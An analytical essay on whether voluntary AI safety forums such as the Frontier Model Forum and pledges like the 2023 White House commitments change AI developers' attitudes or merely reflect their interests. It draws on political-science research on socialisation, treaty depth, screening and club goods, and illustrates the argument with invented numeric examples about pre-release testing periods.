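# Do voluntary AI safety forums change what their members think, or record what they already wanted?

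## The forums, their members, and what a change of attitude would be

Companies that build advanced AI systems compete for customers, staff and computing power. Since 2016 several of them have also met in voluntary bodies to discuss how to make those systems safe, and since 2023 they have signed a series of voluntary joint promises about safety. Governments and researchers have to decide how much weight to give this activity, which depends on how it affects the companies. Taking part may change what a company's leaders think about the risks of their products. Or companies may join, agree and comply only where that already suited them.

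A forum is a standing body whose members meet to discuss AI safety and have no legal obligation to join. A pledge is a set of voluntary commitments that companies sign, with or without a standing body behind it. A forum brings people from the same companies together for years, while companies that sign a pledge may never meet again.

### The two main forums

Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, Google's laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and opened it to charities, universities and campaign groups. It now lists more than 130 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and UNICEF. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is not on the list. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020. The partnership is a charity under American tax law and gets 53%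 of its revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy. In 2025 it published work on a broad range of subjects, including AI-generated media, the workers behind AI systems, demographic data and how developers document the effects of their models.

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies, and its subject is narrower. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 in a joint statement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The founders' definition covered only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, a standard that, read literally, hardly any company could meet for long. The current definition, in Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, covers models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The forum's main concern is severe risk to public safety from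 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber attacks.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. In the Forum's announcement, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented membership as a way to continue work to which Meta had long been committed, and Amazon's David Zapolsky said much the same. Neither suggested that his company expected membership to change its views. Press statements rarely do, so this is weak evidence about why they joined. The two companies brought the membership to six, and a March 2026 summary of the membership page in Longterm Wiki lists the same six. xAI and the Chinese developers are not among them.

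The conditions of entry are fairly demanding on paper. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must

- show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks;
- show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review may delay or suspend a release;
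- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- take part in the forum's workshops and help to pay for its work for at least three years.

Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about half a million dollars a member, a small sum for companies of this size. The forum has the tax status of an American business association and does not lobby. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, previously ran an AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, according to Maginative's *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director*. An operating board of members' representatives oversees him. The founders had promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds. The forum still promised one in September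 2024, but its description of its governance two years later does not mention one.

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's work happens in workstreams, which bring together specialists from the member companies and sometimes from outside. The annual report covers four: biology, cyber attacks, the security of the models themselves, and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. By March 2026 the Forum had added a workstream on nuclear risks. The biology group has published a proposed threshold at which a model's abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards, and the frameworks group has published a technical report on third-party assessment. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in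 their models.

In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, a scheme for rating jailbreaks, the techniques users employ to get past a model's safeguards. It combines scores for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capability, how wide a range of capabilities it opens, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Staff of five member companies supplied supporting comments. Nobody from Meta did, but that is not evidence that Meta has left the forum.

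The forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers from a $12 million pool provided by the four founding companies and several philanthropies. One grantee built a 322-question test of whether a model can help with practical problems in virology. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

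### The main pledges

- July and September 2023: the White House commitments. Seven companies, including all six of the forum's present members, promised the Biden administration among other things that outsiders as well as staff would test their systems before release. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five others made similar promises in September, as The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported. Researchers have since scored the signers on what they did.
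- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose most severe risks they could not keep within limits.
- 29 September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and provides for four layers of safety controls, with no penalties and no timeline. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, relays reports from unnamed sources that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the executives agreed the text, but their companies did not sign.
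- 4 December 2026: the Dumfries House Principles. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles convened in Scotland in September and out of confidential talks that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran afterwards. The drafters did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system, as IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains. Under the ten principles AI must be safe, honest and transparent by design, and humans must always stay in control of it.

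The Dumfries text is only loosely a pledge. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch, but attending commits a company to less than signing does.

### Attitude, stated position, conduct and interest

A company can come out in favour of a safety measure without having changed its mind. For example, a developer might have to decide whether to support outside testing before release. Independent specialists would examine a finished model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen. The developer's attitude is what its decision-makers believe about the risk and want done about it. Its stated position is what it says in public or to governments. Its conduct is what it does, such as whether it gives testers the model, how much time it allows them, and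 whether it delays the launch after a bad result. Its interest is what its business would gain or lose from a testing rule, whatever anyone there believes about the danger.

Suppose the chief executive at first thinks outside testers would find nothing that her own staff miss. The company tells legislators this and gives outsiders no access. A testing rule would delay each of its launches by three weeks.

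Any one of the four can change while the others stay the same. The company's interest changes if it builds a department that can take a model through outside testing in two days while smaller competitors still need weeks. A rule requiring testing would then hurt the competitors more, even though nobody at the company has changed their mind about pathogens and its lobbyists are still making the same arguments. Its stated position changes if the policy team, with a hearing coming up, endorses outside testing in principle but the company submits no model. Its conduct changes if a customer makes testing a condition of a contract worth just enough to cover the cost of the delay, and the company submits the model while still telling legislators that testing is pointless. The chief executive's attitude changes if she sees a rival's test results and concludes that her own staff would have missed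 the same fault, but keeps quiet because the next launch is a month away.

Outsiders can observe a company's stated position and its conduct, and they can often work out its interest. They have to infer its attitude, which is hard when the company is under pressure. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported in June that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for voluntary government review, as OpenAI, Google and others did. If Meta agreed, that would be a change of conduct, but the pressure alone could explain it. The public also can't easily check what a company has agreed to. In September a coalition of advocates was still asking President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

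To join the Frontier Model Forum, an applicant must publicly acknowledge risks, which is a stated position, and show that it supports third-party evaluation, which is conduct. These requirements do not cover what its chief executive privately believes. A member that supports outside testing may have done so before it applied. A difference between members and non-members that existed before anyone joined is a selection effect.

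### Whose attitude

A company's attitude is shorthand for the attitudes of particular people. For outside testing, these are usually the chief executive and the few colleagues who set launch dates, though a board of directors may be able to overrule or replace them. Safety staff run the company's own tests and probably know the most about what the results mean. Policy staff write the submissions to government. Both groups advise and may care a great deal, but neither usually makes the final decision on a release.

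Companies' representatives in forums come largely from policy roles. The annual report lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum's operating board as Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon's cloud business. None of them is a chief executive. The workstreams draw on technical specialists, who work more closely with the models, but it isn't clear that they have more say in what their companies decide.

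A delegate may change her mind while her company does not. An argument for outside testing in a working group might convince her, but she then has to convince a colleague who was not there and who has promised investors a release date. She may fail, take another job, or stop raising the issue. A company can also reverse its policy because a new chief executive has different views, while its delegate goes on making the case she has always made.

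Pledges involve more senior people than workstreams do. According to Stan, the September 2026 accord began when Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House of Representatives talked at a state dinner, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support for it. Such executives can commit a company on the spot, but they met over one lunch to discuss a one-page document, while the staff who meet regularly in workstreams mostly lack that power.

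### What taking part could change

If taking part in a forum affects the people who make decisions, it may change even their aims. For instance, they might come to want to keep a dangerous model off the market even when releasing it would bring no legal penalty, lawsuit or loss of customers.

Alternatively, a company's leaders may keep their aims but change their beliefs about how to achieve them. They still want revenue and no scandal, but evidence from other companies persuades them that outside testers catch faults that would otherwise force an expensive withdrawal. The March 2025 agreement on sharing information could work this way, since a company may learn from a competitor's bad experience.

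The company may also change only its conduct. It hires outside testers because every other member does and its delegates dislike being the exception, but its leaders' views stay the same.

These three developers look alike to an observer because they all now use outside testers, but they would respond differently to new evidence that the testers catch very little. Leaders who took up testing to avoid withdrawals would drop it. Leaders who want dangerous models kept off the market would look for a better test. The company that was keeping up with the others would wait to see what the others did. On the definition above, a new aim or a new belief is a change of attitude, but new conduct alone is not.

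### The two accounts

According to one account, the forums change their members' minds. Developers arrive with partial knowledge and their own firm's habits. Their staff meet competitors who have seen other failures, and scientists whose salaries do not depend on the company. They hear objections that nobody raises at their own company, and they come to regard certain practices as what a responsible developer does. Their views eventually reach the people who set launch dates. A company that joined for its reputation may end up supporting outside testing because its leaders think it necessary, and may keep supporting it when it becomes expensive.

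The rival account is that developers act out of self-interest. A developer joins a forum to get something it already wants, such as a better reputation, a hand in writing standards, early warning of security problems, or perhaps a way to delay legislation. It agrees to rules that it already follows, that burden it little, or that burden its competitors more, and it complies for as long as that remains true. Its delegates may be sincere, but they would have held the same views without the meetings. When the company's interests change, its conduct will change too, whether or not it is still a member.

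## How taking part could change what a developer wants

Political scientists have long argued about whether meetings at international organisations change what governments want. The case that AI forums change their members' minds rests on ideas from that debate, chiefly socialisation, the process by which taking part in a group leads a member to adopt the group's norms. A norm is a shared expectation about how members ought to behave, for instance that a responsible developer lets outsiders test its models.

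### What can happen in a meeting

Two political scientists divided the process into mechanisms. Jeffrey Checkel named strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (2005). Alastair Iain Johnston concentrated on persuasion and social influence in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001), and he added mimicking in *Social States* (2008), his book about China in international institutions. The lists overlap because normative suasion is the same as persuasion, and a company that gives in to social influence is often calculating strategically too, since reputation is one of the rewards.

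Suppose a forum's biology working group is discussing whether every member should give outside specialists three weeks with a new model before release. One company's delegate arrives opposed.

Under strategic calculation, her company has fixed aims and weighs what it would gain or lose. She learns at the meeting that a large customer now asks its suppliers for outside test results. The company starts testing and will stop when the customer stops asking. A deeper change may still begin with calculation. Hooghe (2005) notes in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* that rewards, arguments and other people's example may all push a newcomer the same way at first, and that people can come to believe in a norm they first followed for the reward.

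Mimicking starts when the company has never organised an outside test and does not know how long one takes or what the final report should contain. Its delegate copies another member's procedure because that is easier than designing one, and nobody has to decide whether outside testing is worthwhile. The procedure may outlast the meetings because the company has by then hired staff and signed contracts, but few people will defend it when somebody wants to cut the budget.

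Role playing takes longer. After a year of meetings, the delegate thinks of herself as a member of the working group. She brings test results and answers questions about them because that is what members do, without asking each time whether it benefits the developer. The habit lasts as long as she holds the post, perhaps longer, but her successor has to start again.

Social influence means conforming to gain or keep standing in a group, without changing one's beliefs. The delegate wants the other members' respect. They praise companies that test and go quiet when she explains why hers does not. Eventually her company runs the tests, though it still thinks they are pointless. This change should last only while the group is watching and the company cares about its opinion. Goodman and Jinks (2004), in *How to Influence States*, call a closely related process acculturation and argue that institutions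 meant to use it need a different design.

In persuasion, the delegate arrives with an opinion and some willingness to hear it challenged. Suppose a virologist shows the group several of a model's answers that the developer's own staff had judged harmless, and explains which of them would help someone grow a dangerous virus. The delegate cannot fault the explanation and changes her mind. Because no reward or threat produced the new belief, she should keep it after the meetings end unless she sees better evidence. Persuasion is the only one of the five mechanisms that changes an attitude by definition, although someone who plays a role for long enough may come to believe in it.

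### Conditions for persuasion at the Frontier Model Forum

Argument works better under some conditions than others. The conditions below come from Johnston, from Checkel's *Why Comply?*, and from later research on how often delegates meet. The Frontier Model Forum satisfies some of them.

- The problem is new, so participants have few settled opinions to defend. Much of the Forum's subject was new when it began work. It called its classification of biological safety tests (December 2024) and its scheme for reporting the results (March 2025) "preliminary". The policy staff on its board, however, probably arrived with firm views on regulation.
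- The group is small. With six members, the Forum is about as small as such a body can be. Its annual report gives no figure for the size of the working groups.
- Participants meet often. Taninchev (2015), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence*, argues that more interaction gives delegates more chances to persuade one another. The Forum describes its biology meetings as bi-monthly, which could mean six a year or twenty-four. There is some continuity of people: three of the five who supplied comments on the jailbreak scheme in late 2026, from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, also appear as board members in the annual report.
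- The setting is private, so that people can concede a point without an audience. The biology group's reporting scheme separates what companies should tell the public, what they should tell only trusted experts and what they should keep to themselves. But the other people in the room work for competitors, and a delegate who admits that her company's tests missed something may be helping a rival.
- Participants respect the experts who address them. Biosafety specialists from outside the companies attend the biology meetings, so a delegate does not have to take a competitor's word about a pathogen.

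Persuasion therefore seems plausible in the biology group, at least on technical questions. But these conditions apply to the people who attend, not to those who set launch dates.

The members' March 2025 agreement to share information could help arguments reach further into the companies. The Frontier Model Forum says it covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and the corruption of training data; threats, including people who try to gain unauthorised access to models and the methods they use; and capabilities of concern, including a model's ability to act autonomously and to help with weapons or cyber attacks.

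A company has commercial reasons to want news of vulnerabilities and threats, because an attacker who got into a rival's model may try the company's model next. It can exchange such news for years without changing its attitudes. On 16 February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a progress update on its sharing of threats and vulnerabilities, so the arrangement was still in use eleven months after the members signed. Self-interest would explain this practical achievement just as well as socialisation would.

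News of a dangerous capability could do more than a shared jailbreak to change what a developer thinks. Suppose one developer finds that its unreleased model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in growing a virus, and it tells the others. Their leaders now have reason to believe that their own next models will do the same, and they may test for it when they otherwise would not have. The news would have changed their beliefs, though perhaps not their aims. Because such a disclosure also tells competitors something about how good the developer's model is, a regular flow of them would be stronger evidence that the forum changes its members than any number of shared jailbreaks.

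### Professions and expert communities

Norms also spread between companies whose executives never meet. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike. Governments and powerful customers demand the same things of all of them, uncertain organisations copy successful ones, and professionals carry a common idea of good practice into whichever organisation employs them. Professionals share this idea because they trained at the same universities, read the same journals and belong to the same associations. Employers reinforce it by hiring and promoting people with similar backgrounds.

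AI safety staff could carry standards from one developer to another in this way. A specialist who learned at one developer to test whether every model could help people misuse pathogens might consider it negligent to skip the test at the next. If she runs the testing team there, she could change her new employer's conduct without a decision by its executives. Engineers who review one another's nuclear plants can similarly take home stricter standards for routine maintenance. She would still have to persuade someone else if the test affected the budget or the launch date.

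The political scientist Peter Haas described a more organised version in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Politicians who do not understand a technical problem turn to these experts, who tell them what is at stake and which options are sensible. The experts can shape what a government wants because it did not know beforehand. A chief executive deciding how much biological knowledge is too much for a public model is in a similar position.

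The Frontier Model Forum is doing some of the work that such a community needs. Its jailbreak ratings are meant to create shared standards for judging evidence, and it plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. It invited outside comments until 21 December 2026. Its AI Safety Fund, which helps to pay for new tests, gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee has written about 1,000 prompts to test whether a model would help with a bacterial weapon. The developers provided part of that money, which may make the experts less willing to press conclusions that the developers dislike.

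Both routes make it harder to credit the forums with a change, because specialists change jobs, read one another's papers and attend the same conferences whether or not their employers belong to a forum. If developers come to adopt the same practice, their staff may have caused it, and a forum may have done little more than speed it up.

### Officials who spent years inside

Hooghe tested socialisation in the European Commission, the European Union's executive, where it had the best chance of working. The Commission hires and promotes its own staff, and the treaties require it to put the European interest above national ones. She surveyed its most senior permanent officials in 1996, when 105 of 204 responded, and in 2002, when 93 of 230 did. She combined their answers to two questions into a 1-to-7 scale of support for supranationalism, here the view that European institutions rather than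 member states should be at the centre of EU government. She then estimated how much support rose with each year of service, controlling for factors such as home country, party ideology and earlier career.

Officials' support rose by 0.014 points with each year of service, too little to distinguish from zero. At that rate, an official who began as neutral, at 4 on the scale, would need 71 years to reach 5. For the 78 officials who had joined before the age of 30, the rate was 0.077 points a year, so the same change would take 13 years. Officials from federal countries such as Germany and Belgium were more supportive than those from Britain or France, and country of origin mattered more than length of service. Newcomers told Hooghe that they spent their first months working out how the place functioned. She saw little of the copying that Johnston's concept of mimicking predicts.

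Averaged over 13 policy areas, 65% of the senior Commission officials favoured making decisions at European level, against 56% of national elites and 53% of the public. This gap alone doesn't show that working at the Commission changed the officials' views, because most of what Hooghe could explain about those views went back to their lives before they joined.

She also found that what best explained officials' views depended on the norm. Their backgrounds explained more than their interests did about their views on supranationalism, a broad principle whose effect on any one official's career is hard to predict. Whether nationality should influence appointments bears directly on who gets promoted, and in 1996 career and national incentives explained far more about officials' views on that question than socialisation did. That pattern had gone by 2002, after a scandal had led the Commission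 to change its personnel rules. A developer's views on whether AI is dangerous in general resemble officials' views on the broad principle, while its views on a three-week delay to a launch are more like their views on promotion.

The study's main weakness is that Hooghe compared people with different lengths of service instead of following the same people over time. Officials who disliked the Commission's mission may have left early, which would make service appear to change views more than it did. Or officials who joined earlier may have started with less favourable views than their successors, which would hide a real effect. More than half of those she interviewed in 1996 had left by September 2001.

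A forum's delegates are more like the national civil servants who attend working groups of the EU's Council, where governments negotiate, than like Commission officials, because they work for the forum's members rather than for the forum itself. In *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, Beyers (2005) examined whether long exposure to Council meetings shifts these civil servants' allegiance towards Europe. According to Hooghe's summary of his results, they take their cues mainly from home.

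### Governments that join the same organisations

Studies of whole governments have found more support for the socialisation account. Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, tested whether belonging to the same organisations made pairs of countries' interests more alike over time. They counted organisations with a standing structure and found strong statistical support for convergence, worldwide and within regions.

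Interests are hard to observe. Researchers usually infer a country's interests from its votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2022), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Have a Socialization Effect on Member State Preferences?*, object that powerful states buy votes with aid and that allies agree in advance how to vote. Diplomats told them that EU members meet every morning during Assembly sessions to settle a common position, and that there is considerable pressure to follow it. Two countries may therefore vote alike for years while wanting different things.

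Chelotti and colleagues therefore turned to the speeches that governments give at the Assembly's annual General Debate, which they write without consulting one another. A computer program scored each speech by how closely its vocabulary resembled the EU's statement and how closely it resembled Russia's, and the researchers repeated the exercise with the United States in Russia's place. The data covered 162 countries from 1971 to 2014. The shift towards the EU associated with full membership was at least twice as large as the one associated with candidate status, and members did not drift back. If governments had echoed the EU only to get in, their speeches should have been closest to the EU's before they joined and drifted away afterwards. In 1995, the ten countries that would join in 2004 backed only about a quarter of the EU foreign-policy declarations they were invited to support. After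 joining, they spoke more about climate change, development and gender equality.

This is the best evidence that membership itself can change what a government wants, but it is not conclusive. Speeches record a government's stated position, which may differ from what it wants. EU members also continue to receive money and market access, and to be bound by legal obligations, long after they join, so the incentives weaken but do not disappear. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, argues that in the Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms, lasting compliance depended on the conditions that the EU and NATO attached to membership. Chelotti and colleagues limit their finding to the EU, which they chose because it is the international organisation most likely to show the effect.

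In *The Company You Keep* (2010), which The Journalist's Resource summarises, Brian Greenhill used records of human-rights abuses in 137 countries between 1982 and 2000 to test whether international organisations spread respect for human rights among their member governments, even when the organisations work on other issues. In *Norm Transmission in International Organizations* (2012), he reports that members' practices still converged when he left out the organisations most directly concerned with human rights. Those organisations' inspections and rules therefore cannot fully explain the convergence, and a government's associations with other governments seem to matter in themselves.

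But governments choose which organisations to join. *Democratization and International Organizations* presents evidence from 1965 to 2000 that countries tend to join international organisations after they have begun to turn democratic, and that they pick ones whose members are mostly democracies. A government that had already decided to stop torturing its critics could therefore appear to have learned to do so from the other members. The paper also found that countries were less likely to slide back towards autocracy once they had joined, so membership may help to preserve a change that it did not cause. Greenhill's results also do not show why practices converge. A government may treat prisoners better because its officials have come to think torture is wrong, or because they are tired of being criticised at summits.

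### What does not carry over to competing companies

One obstacle is that members' views have had little time to change. The Frontier Model Forum had existed for about three and a half years at the end of 2026. In that time, a person's views would move about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale at the rate Hooghe found among Commission officials who joined young, or a twentieth of a point at the rate for all officials. Nobody has measured the rate for AI delegates, but the comparison suggests that any large change in members' views by now would need another explanation, or much stronger persuasion than the Commission's.

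Competition also makes it harder for a forum to change what a developer wants. A developer that becomes convinced it should wait three weeks before each launch may lose customers to one that does not, and the loss will be visible within months. A government that adopts its neighbours' view of human rights doesn't risk losing its citizens to a less scrupulous rival in this way. Competition law also limits what rival companies may safely discuss. Delegates can describe a jailbreak, but an agreement among competitors to delay their products could attract regulators' scrutiny. Some of the most important arguments about safety are therefore hard to have at a forum.

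The Forum also has far less power over its members than the EU has. It cannot pass laws, pay subsidies or open markets, and a company that left would lose little beyond some reputation and access to information. This weakens any pressure to conform. It would also make a lasting change in members' conduct easier to interpret, because fewer rewards and penalties could explain it.

In some respects companies may be easier to change than governments. AI researchers often move between developers and take their professional habits with them, while diplomats seldom go to work for another country. Authority is also more concentrated in a company. A foreign ministry has to get the agreement of ministers, a legislature and allied governments, but at some developers a chief executive and a few colleagues can change the testing policy in an afternoon. Persuading those few people could therefore change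 a company much faster than a government.

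## How interests alone could produce the same record

A developer whose leaders never change their minds may still join a forum, help to write its rules and keep all of them. It might do so because it already wanted what the rules require, because the rules require little, because it benefits from a reputation the members share, or because it wants to head off a law.

### Who joins, and what they agree

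In an invented example, five developers, left to themselves, would let outsiders test each new model before release for 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 days respectively.

All five form a forum, and any of them can block a rule or leave. They settle on 10 days of testing, and a year later the forum truthfully reports full compliance, though nobody has added a day of testing. The rule is the strictest one that the least willing member will accept. That member gains the most from it, because it can tell customers that it meets the industry standard and gives up only its fees and some staff time. Outsiders see five competitors with a common rule and no violations.

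Now suppose that only the developers that test for 30, 60 and 90 days form a forum, which requires at least 30 days of testing. Its members average 60 days and the two companies outside average 15. A researcher who compared the groups would find that members test four times as long, but once again nobody has changed, so the whole gap is a selection effect. The three members gain a way to distinguish themselves from the other two with almost no extra effort, because they already met the requirement.

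The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions could produce this kind of gap, because they select for some of the good conduct that members show afterwards.

### Why high compliance may mean little

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law noticed that governments mostly keep their treaties although they are rarely punished for breaking them. They concluded that consultation and technical help do more for compliance than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to write and seldom negotiate ones they expect to break. They compared the scholars to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts to find out whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She finds no more wrong notes in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, than in a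 district that has cut nothing, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

Downs and his co-authors therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. Both invented forums have a depth of zero. A 30-day rule for all five developers would have some depth, since one would have to add 20 days and another 10.

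Deeper agreements are harder to keep because members gain more by cheating. In one illustration, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no treaty, and each punishes a violation by temporarily suspending the treaty. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5% tariff cut. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, and even a permanent one cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%, because beyond that point a government gains more from cheating today than it loses when cooperation ends. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs and interest rate. A voluntary forum can do very little to punish its members, so by this reasoning they will keep only shallow rules.

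The historical evidence mostly fits this explanation. The second round of American and Soviet arms talks in the 1970s produced a treaty that cut missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol came before governments ratified it. For more than twenty years, oil tanker operators ignored limits on what their ships could discharge at sea. Compliance became almost perfect after a new agreement required special ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost operators about $20,000 a day.

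The treaties on missiles and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they required large cuts and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept them as exceptions but doubt that they were as deep as they look, since the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. This may be right, but it also shows a weakness in their measure. Depth depends on a guess about what states would have done without the agreement, and a sceptic can nearly always guess that they would have done the same.

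They also suggest getting deeper rules by admitting only governments that will seldom need to break them. That could be why many ambitious agreements have few members. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum might be able to agree on more than a group of sixty could, though a group may also be small because its members agreed from the start.

### Do agreements screen or constrain?

Political scientists have tried to measure how much of a treaty's apparent effect is selection. Their test case was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions. In 2000, Beth Simmons estimated that accepting it made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after controlling for economic conditions.

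Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reexamined Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, and non-signatories did so in 76%. But most of the improvement came before governments signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. In those four years they behaved much like governments that had already signed. The IMF usually encouraged members to sign only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions.

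Ordinary statistical controls cannot remove the influence of something unmeasured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a government signs, one for whether a signatory restricts payments, and one for whether a non-signatory does. Each equation has an error term for the influences missing from the data. If the errors in the signing equation are correlated with those in the other two, something unmeasured affects both decisions. For signatories the correlation was -0.53, so the unmeasured influences that made governments more likely to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After allowing for this, she found that signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a government had lifted them, and had almost no effect later. She concluded that Article VIII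 works mainly as a screen, because only governments that intend to comply will make the effort to qualify.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both. A government may sign in good faith, later be tempted to restrict payments during a crisis, and hold back because its reputation is at stake. It may also lift restrictions before signing to make sure it can keep its promise, in which case the treaty caused that earlier improvement too. Von Stein had anticipated that argument, noting that governments were more likely to restrict payments in later years than in the year they signed, which would be odd if they were trying to build a reputation.

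The statistical objections are more damaging. Von Stein's signing equation includes a marker for the years after signature, which perfectly predicts that a government has signed, so the method cannot give reliable estimates. Simmons and Hopkins also reran her model assuming no unmeasured selection. The first-year effect was 13.7 points, against 9.8 when they replicated her full version, so selection accounted for only about four points. Most of the difference between her result and the original one came from other choices, especially how to control for the time since a government's last restrictions.

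They then paired new signatories with non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. The members of each pair were also similar in other ways, including openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which served as signs of political will. They found partners for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their partners (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

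That is a wide interval, and pairing countries on observable traits does not rule out differences that researchers cannot observe. Still, von Stein's own estimate for the first year is above zero, so selection probably does not explain everything. The dispute has limited bearing on whether minds changed, though, because Simmons and Hopkins argue that governments keep their word to protect their reputations, which is a matter of interest. If they are right, Article VIII changed what governments did without necessarily changing what anyone thought about restrictions.

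### Buying a shared reputation

Reputation can also be a reason to join. Economists call something a club good if many people can enjoy it at once but others can be shut out, such as a subscription television channel. Potoski and Prakash (2003) apply the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. A firm could cut its pollution on its own, but if it does so as a member of a respected programme, it also shares the programme's good reputation.

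A hospital buying an AI system probably can't judge how well the developer tested it, but it may have heard of the forum the developer belongs to. Suppose, in the invented example, that each extra day of testing costs a developer $1 million and that membership of the 30-day forum brings $12 million in new contracts. The developer that tests for 20 days can join by adding 10, and comes out $2 million ahead. The one that tests for 10 days would have to add 20 and would lose $8 million, so it doesn't join. The first developer now tests for longer even though its leaders still think the extra days are a waste of time. If hospitals stop asking about membership, it will go back to 20 days.

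An outsider who looked only at averages could miss this change. The members' average falls from 60 days to 52.5 because the newcomer tests for less time than most members. The one company still outside tests for 10 days, so the gap between the two groups shrinks from 45 days to 42.5, even though the forum has just caused extra testing for the first time.

A club of this kind has to decide how strict to be. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe a tension between attracting members and upholding standards in programmes run by the American environmental regulator. A lower standard attracts more firms but requires less of each. *Green Clubs*, an economic model of such programmes, also allows for crowding, in which the reputation is worth less to each member as more firms share it. A label that every developer carries would not help the hospital to choose. Members who want to stand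 out therefore have a reason to keep the club small and its rules fairly strict, regardless of how dangerous they think their models are.

### Forestalling regulation

Companies that fear a law have a different reason to restrain themselves, and Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built an economic model of it in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. People who want a law have to spend time and money organising, learning about the subject and lobbying. If companies improve their conduct enough beforehand, a law would add too little to justify the campaign.

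Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the five developers have their 10-day rule and voters could campaign for a law requiring 60 days from everyone. Voters value each day in the required minimum at one unit and would lose 35 units by campaigning. The law would add 50 days, so they campaign. But if the forum raises its own rule to 26 days, the law would add only 34, and they don't campaign. The two least willing developers then test for 26 days instead of 60. Voters also end up slightly better off, with 26 units instead of the 25 left after a successful campaign. Maxwell and colleagues set out the conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off. They also report that firms reduced their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew.

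The two developers in the example that already test for 60 and 90 days have no reason to fear the law and might even support it, since it would burden only their competitors. The other three want to avoid it, and the one that tests for 10 days will accept a stricter voluntary rule to do so. A threat of legislation can therefore get all five to accept a stricter rule without changing anyone's opinion about testing.

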